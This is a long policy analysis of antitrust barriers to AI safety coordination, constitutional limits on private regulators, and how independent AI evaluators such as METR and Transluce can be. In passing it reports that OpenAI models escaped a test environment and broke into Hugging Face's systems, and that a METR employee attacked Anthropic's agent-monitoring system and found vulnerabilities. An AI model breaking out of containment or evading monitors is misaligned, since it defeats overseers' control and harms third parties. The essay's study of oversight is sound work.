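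The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. Amodei argues that commercial incentives can drive developers into a "race to the bottom" on safety. This is close to the argument the Court rejected, so he was probably right that this part of his plan needs government help.

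Legally, certification falls between sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down. If a body's tests take six weeks, every member's release slips by six weeks, but the delay is a by-product of finding out whether the model is safe. The body would be hard to defend if its members lengthened the tests to buy time or agreed that nobody would release anything before June.

On 18 September, without waiting for the agencies to decide, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver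 as evidence that the companies knew the risk, but do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The suit also shows the limits of agency guidance. A Justice Department letter approving a safety project would not bind consumers or state attorneys general, though a judge might find it persuasive. Only Congress can create an exemption. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, it would cover warnings, but not a joint decision to slow down or to refuse a rival a certificate. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

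In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quoted antitrust specialists, most of whom opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One thought that a standards body could address the safety concerns under existing law. Another pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

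The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained in its response to a federal inquiry about new guidelines. A proposal published in Lawfare would have the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would be an easy way to reassure developers who test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating to do in September.

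The companies that signed the White House accord promised the president that they would meet and set standards, but that promise does not by itself protect whatever they agree at the meeting from antitrust law. In 1940, in a case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme did not make it immune. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Companies could obey limits set by Congress without making any agreement with their rivals.

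### Why a private regulator needs an agency above it

Congress might prefer to let a private body set such limits. The classic warning against this is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and a majority of the miners fix working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck it down, objecting that Congress had given power to private people whose interests may be "adverse to the interests of others in the same business". Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards only proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. So a private body may help to regulate if it works under an agency that makes the decisions.

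Courts have argued for several years over how much control a federal agency must have over a private regulator, mostly in cases about horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power over doping and track safety, under FTC oversight. Five of its nine board members must come from outside the industry. The statute also bars anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers from the entire board, so the four industry members know racing but have no current stake in those horses. This is stricter than anything in the published AI plans except Amodei's proposal for a federal agency.

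Even so, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that the racing law was unconstitutional because the FTC had to accept any rule consistent with the statute and could not rewrite one. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC add to and change the rules. Two other appeals courts then upheld the amended law. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement in 2024 but struck down the enforcement powers, because the authority could investigate and sue without the FTC's control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals courts' judgments and told them to reconsider. Days earlier, it had upheld a telephone subsidy fund in which a private company does the calculations but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

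The independent majority did not settle the delegation question, but who holds the seats matters more under a related rule. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress could not give Amtrak, the passenger railway, regulatory power over the freight railways that compete with it for track. The judges reasoned that giving a self-interested company power over its competitors denies those competitors due process. If Congress handed binding power to an authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled, Meta and Cohere could make the same argument. An independent majority and a strict conflict rule would weaken that argument considerably.

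FINRA has faced the same challenge over its power to expel a broker. It accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, of violating an order more than 35,000 times, and began an expedited case to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and Alpine would probably have closed before the review. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the lack of prior review was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. One of the three judges would have stopped the whole proceeding. The court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is lawful, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

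For an AI regulator, this suggests that an agency should be able to review a refusal before it takes effect. The analogy is imperfect, because a developer that can't release one model still has others to sell, so a court might see less harm in making it wait. But a quick review would suit both sides, since a model that waits three months may be out of date, and a dangerous one should not go on sale during an appeal. Agency control would also reduce the antitrust risk. Courts have held that securities regulation displaces antitrust law where the two would conflict, largely because the SEC supervises what brokers and exchanges do together.

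It is difficult to find an agency that can supervise such a body. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas considers a FINRA for AI in a 2026 paper (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). He finds a serious case for delegation, because the government has little AI expertise and its rulemaking is too slow. He also warns that audited self-regulation has recurring failures and constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge. Officials without AI expertise could not easily rewrite a private body's rules or review its verdicts, as the racing and Alpine rulings would require. Congress would therefore have to pay for a competent staff at the agency even if the private body ran every test.

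## Can an evaluator be independent when the developer pays it and grants it access?

Even a well-staffed agency, or a board with no developer members, relies on someone's report about what a model can do. If the developer chose and paid the tester and decided what the tester could see, the board may vote independently on evidence that the developer shaped. Economists measured how much damage such an arrangement can do in an Indian state where factories hired their own pollution auditors.

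### Factory auditors in Gujarat

By 2009 the state of Gujarat had long required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid an auditor from a list of state-approved firms, and the auditor measured the pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 473 factories either to keep this system or to try a new one for two years.

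Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and the fee was high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. A separate technical team then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technical team's.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Even a board made up entirely of public members, judging 100 of these factories from the audit reports, would have passed 93 of them, including at least 52 that were over the limit.

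Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it did not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest about the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from how the auditors worked and did not depend on finding more honest people.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The regulator later adopted random assignment for its ordinary audits.

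### What would work for AI

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some would also be easier to copy than others.

Central payment is the simplest, since it needs only a fund and a way to collect fees. Random assignment needs auditors who can replace one another, as Gujarat's could because they all measured the same few pollutants. But an AI evaluator that specialises in biological risks may know little about whether a model deceives its users, so a lottery could easily pick the wrong one. The pool of AI evaluators is also small. METR, a non-profit that is probably the best-known evaluator of frontier models, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

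A fund can reward auditors for accuracy only if it can find out whether they were right. Checking this would in one way be easier for AI than for factory emissions, which vary from day to day, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and a second evaluator can put the same questions to it. But the second evaluator would need the developer's permission, and many assessments of AI end in a judgement instead of a measurement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings.

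In a companion experiment in Gujarat, the same economists roughly doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories, and pollution hardly changed. On the extra visits, inspectors mostly found moderate violations, which the regulator rarely punished, although it had the power to close factories. More frequent AI audits would probably also achieve little if nobody acted on the findings.

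### Familiar auditors and disclosed conflicts

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied almost 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

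These audits were not assigned at random, and factories that paid for their own may already have been better run. The evidence on payment is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. But the result on repeat visits points to a problem that central payment would not solve. An auditor who returns to the same people every year may come to trust them too much or stop noticing faults that a newcomer would see.

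Many AI proposals rely on evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their experiment, one person guessed how much money was in a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. An adviser who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

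In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about the arrangement, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice by less than $3 more than those who did not, which was too little to offset the $4 increase, and they earned less money. Cain and colleagues thought that disclosure made some advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and led others to exaggerate because they expected the guesser to discount their advice.

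An AI evaluator that hopes for work from a developer could feel the same licence once a footnote has disclosed that interest. But the advisers in that experiment could not refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one, and more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure should therefore work better for ties that an evaluator can decline, such as a consulting contract, than for ties it can't do without, such as access to the model.

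### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but developers give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC reported, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR could therefore stay solvent if it lost any one developer's goodwill, but it would lose access to that developer's models, and testing such models is its purpose.

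Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, publishes unusually detailed figures on its funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. The policy allows them but bars funders from controlling what Transluce publishes.

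Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for outside audits, has taken money from employees of leading AI companies. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he described these donors as people who "would like to see more accountability". They may want strict tests, but employees usually hold shares in their company, so a damaging report could also make them poorer. AVERI has also taken money from the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents. That company profits if more customers demand audits.

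Other evaluators have a more direct tie. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards from inside the company. CNBC quotes Anthropic as explaining that the work was urgent and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". As with Gujarat's factories, the client chooses the auditor and pays the bill, although Faculty also has a reputation with other clients to protect.

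An evaluator's independence may depend more on who can withdraw its funding than on where the funding came from. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a developer's free computing credits as only partly so. By that reasoning, a two-year grant from an Anthropic shareholder might leave an evaluator freer than a monthly allowance of credits from Anthropic.

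Staff also move between developers and evaluators, as Brundage did. A former employee knows a company's weak points, and may be either more critical of it or more forgiving. Former colleagues may want to hire the evaluator back. The earlier evidence on lawyers and patent examiners suggests that the effect of such job prospects depends on the occupation.

### Who decides what an evaluator sees

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that developers can choose when to bring in an assessor and how deeply to involve them. For several years, most evaluators tested models through the same kind of outside access that customers have. Such testing reveals little about how a company uses AI internally.

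In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. METR took no payment for this work, so only access and time limited what it could learn.

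METR then studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

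Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence in its conclusions, and that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Both reasons are plausible. METR's access also did not stop it from publishing a criticism that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. But because of the redactions, an outside board could not check METR's conclusion the way economists checked the Nasdaq dealers' prices.

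It is also unclear which finding Anthropic would have preferred, so its conflict of interest may not have biased the result in the direction people expect. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster progress may alarm regulators but attract investors.

An evaluator's access also depends on whether the company's staff feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and CNBC reported both accounts without establishing which is correct. Even if OpenAI is right, its other staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

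Adan and colleagues looked at 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test, but not the computing power, data and model access behind it, were never more than partially independent. This follows partly from their definition, which counts an evaluator as independent only if it can continue its work without a provider's approval. Still, the study distinguishes designing a test from controlling the resources needed to run it. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, for example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks and translated data, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model.

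### A standard that evaluators wrote

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent outside evaluations. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Staff of Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio helped write the standard, and all three organisations adopted it early. These evaluators therefore helped set the criteria for their own independence. They knew the practical problems well, but they also had an interest in a standard they could meet.

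AEF-1 covers the evaluator's working conditions as well as its ties to the developer. The evaluator must be able to ask the model open-ended questions and, ideally, examine its internal workings. It needs enough computing power to test repeatedly and follow up on unexpected results, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

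Under requirement 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under 2.3, the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Under 2.4, it must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist includes specific questions, such as whether evaluation staff also work for the company or its direct competitors.

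The Forum added five conditions in September 2026 for evaluators who work inside a developer, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

- No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.
- Developers should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
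- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to narrow redactions made within a time limit.
- Developers should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering results, and its funding should survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's 12 members are too close to the industry to oversee it. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman applied a test from METR's own policy by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the result materially less. He suggested imagining the same ties around oil or tobacco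 companies.

Some people from the project responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he answered in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), where he argued that the standard leaves large loopholes. He reports no other reply.

His clearest point is that the checklist question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for a developer, so it misses someone who left last month or is waiting for a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. He is right about the question's wording, but the general duty in 2.4 covers any relevant potential conflict. That plainly includes a pending offer from the company under test, so an evaluator who followed the whole standard would have to disclose it.

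One member of the team that assessed Anthropic this autumn was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", but Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosures in METR's own report. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the move. Questions about past jobs and pending offers would easily fix these omissions. But disclosing the job talks did not remove the conflict, and the coin-jar experiment is a reason to keep such people off the team.

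Bak-Coleman is also right that requirement 2.2 mentions control only by the company under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, and the evaluator would only have to disclose the stake. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November. Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's investment might make an assessor too harsh instead of too lenient.

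The Forum's September conditions go further than AEF-1 here because they rule out ownership or governance by any frontier developer, though they would probably still permit a small stake like Anthropic's. The EU's rules for certifiers are stricter because they also require independence from the provider's competitors. California's new law has much the same gap as AEF-1.

The rule on family ties covers a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a founder who leaves an AI company, transfers their shares to a sister who still works there, and then evaluates the company. None of the checklist questions would reveal the sister's shares. A longer list of relatives would help, but it would still miss close friends, so the general duty is needed alongside any list.

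His objection about donors is harder to answer. He argues that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Even the more open Transluce policy counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when the money arrived. The published percentages would therefore omit outside investors and former employees who kept valuable shares. Evaluators could ask large donors to declare such holdings, though they might lose some donations.

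The most serious problem, which no disclosure rule can solve, is that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that this incentive doesn't always prevent criticism. But the public sees only the criticisms that evaluators choose to publish, and can't know which ones they left out.

Bak-Coleman's claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured" goes beyond his evidence. He documents ties but does not compare what closely tied and less closely tied evaluators reported about the same model. Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence of a shift towards what the industry wants, and proof that the industry caused it. Some officials in the Trump administration distrust the same evaluators because they consider them too hostile to AI companies. Neither complaint proves bias, but either could reduce public trust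 in the reports.

### Separating payment from choice

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the remedy closest to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer reward a lenient firm with more work or drop a strict one. The fee would be optional, however, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out, as it can under California's scheme, unless a law or a large customer required the audit.

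The clearinghouse would not by itself let an auditor see anything the developer wanted to hide. The proposal's four main recommendations also do not include re-checking a sample of each auditor's work, the part of the Gujarat system most likely to expose a careless audit. The clearinghouse would also give the government a way to influence evaluators. An administration that disliked certain evaluators could press it to refuse them accreditation, and the proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan pressure.

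### Widening the question

A developer can also influence an audit by narrowing what it covers. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She runs the firm that certified Anthropic's management system and sells the kind of accredited assessment she recommends, but her warning also applies to that firm's certificates.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) treats scope as a central concern, arguing that badly designed assessment could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for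 published audits at 391 employers and found them at only 18. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered their tools.

Setting the scope of an audit in law would stop developers from choosing easy questions, but an auditor could still answer a hard question leniently, and companies could still lobby over what the law covers.

### Grading the depth of an audit

AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, and more than 30 co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 roughly matches today's practice, with limited testing and restricted access. Level 4 would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty, according to The Decoder. With these levels, a hospital that bought an AI system could tell whether its auditor had spent a week with a customer's account or a year checking the developer's internal records. Brundage expects insurers and large customers to demand deeper audits.

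The levels would make restricted access visible, and a developer that refused full access would get a lower grade. This would make it easier for outsiders to reward strict auditors. But a deep audit by a firm that depends on the developer could still earn a high grade, unless the grading also covered who chose and paid the auditor.

### Permanent access

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with access comparable to that of the company's own safety staff. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

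Under such terms, an evaluator would no longer need a new invitation for every model, and a developer could not easily time the evaluator's visits. The final report on Anthropic would probably have contained more of METR's evidence. But the developer could decline to renew the contract. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such evaluators, but only Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement, and no law requires either company to continue.

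Working in the same office for years would also worsen the problem that Short and colleagues found with repeat visits. Evaluators would eat lunch with the people they assess, share their worries and hear about vacancies. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect developers' secrets. To protect the evaluation, these periods would have to bar evaluators from taking jobs at the developer they assess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission always has inspectors stationed at power plants, but it limits how long each one stays at the same site.

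| Remedy | Influence it reduces | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Choosing a lenient auditor, or threatening its income | Limits on access, job offers, and the option to stay out |
| Rules on scope | Steering the audit towards minor risks | Payment, choice of auditor, and lenient judgement |
| Assurance levels | Passing off a shallow audit as a deep one | Payment and choice of auditor |
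| Permanent access | Hiding internal evidence and timing the visits | Refusing to renew, familiarity, and job offers |

A clearinghouse could also choose the permanent evaluators, pay them from the pooled fees and move them to another developer every two years. A second team could repeat some of their tests before each move. Developers would reasonably object to evaluators who had just come from a rival, because an evaluator would leave with knowledge of unreleased models. Short postings, strict confidentiality and a ban on discussing one developer's methods with another would reduce this risk but not remove it, and they would make the job less attractive to the few people who can do it.
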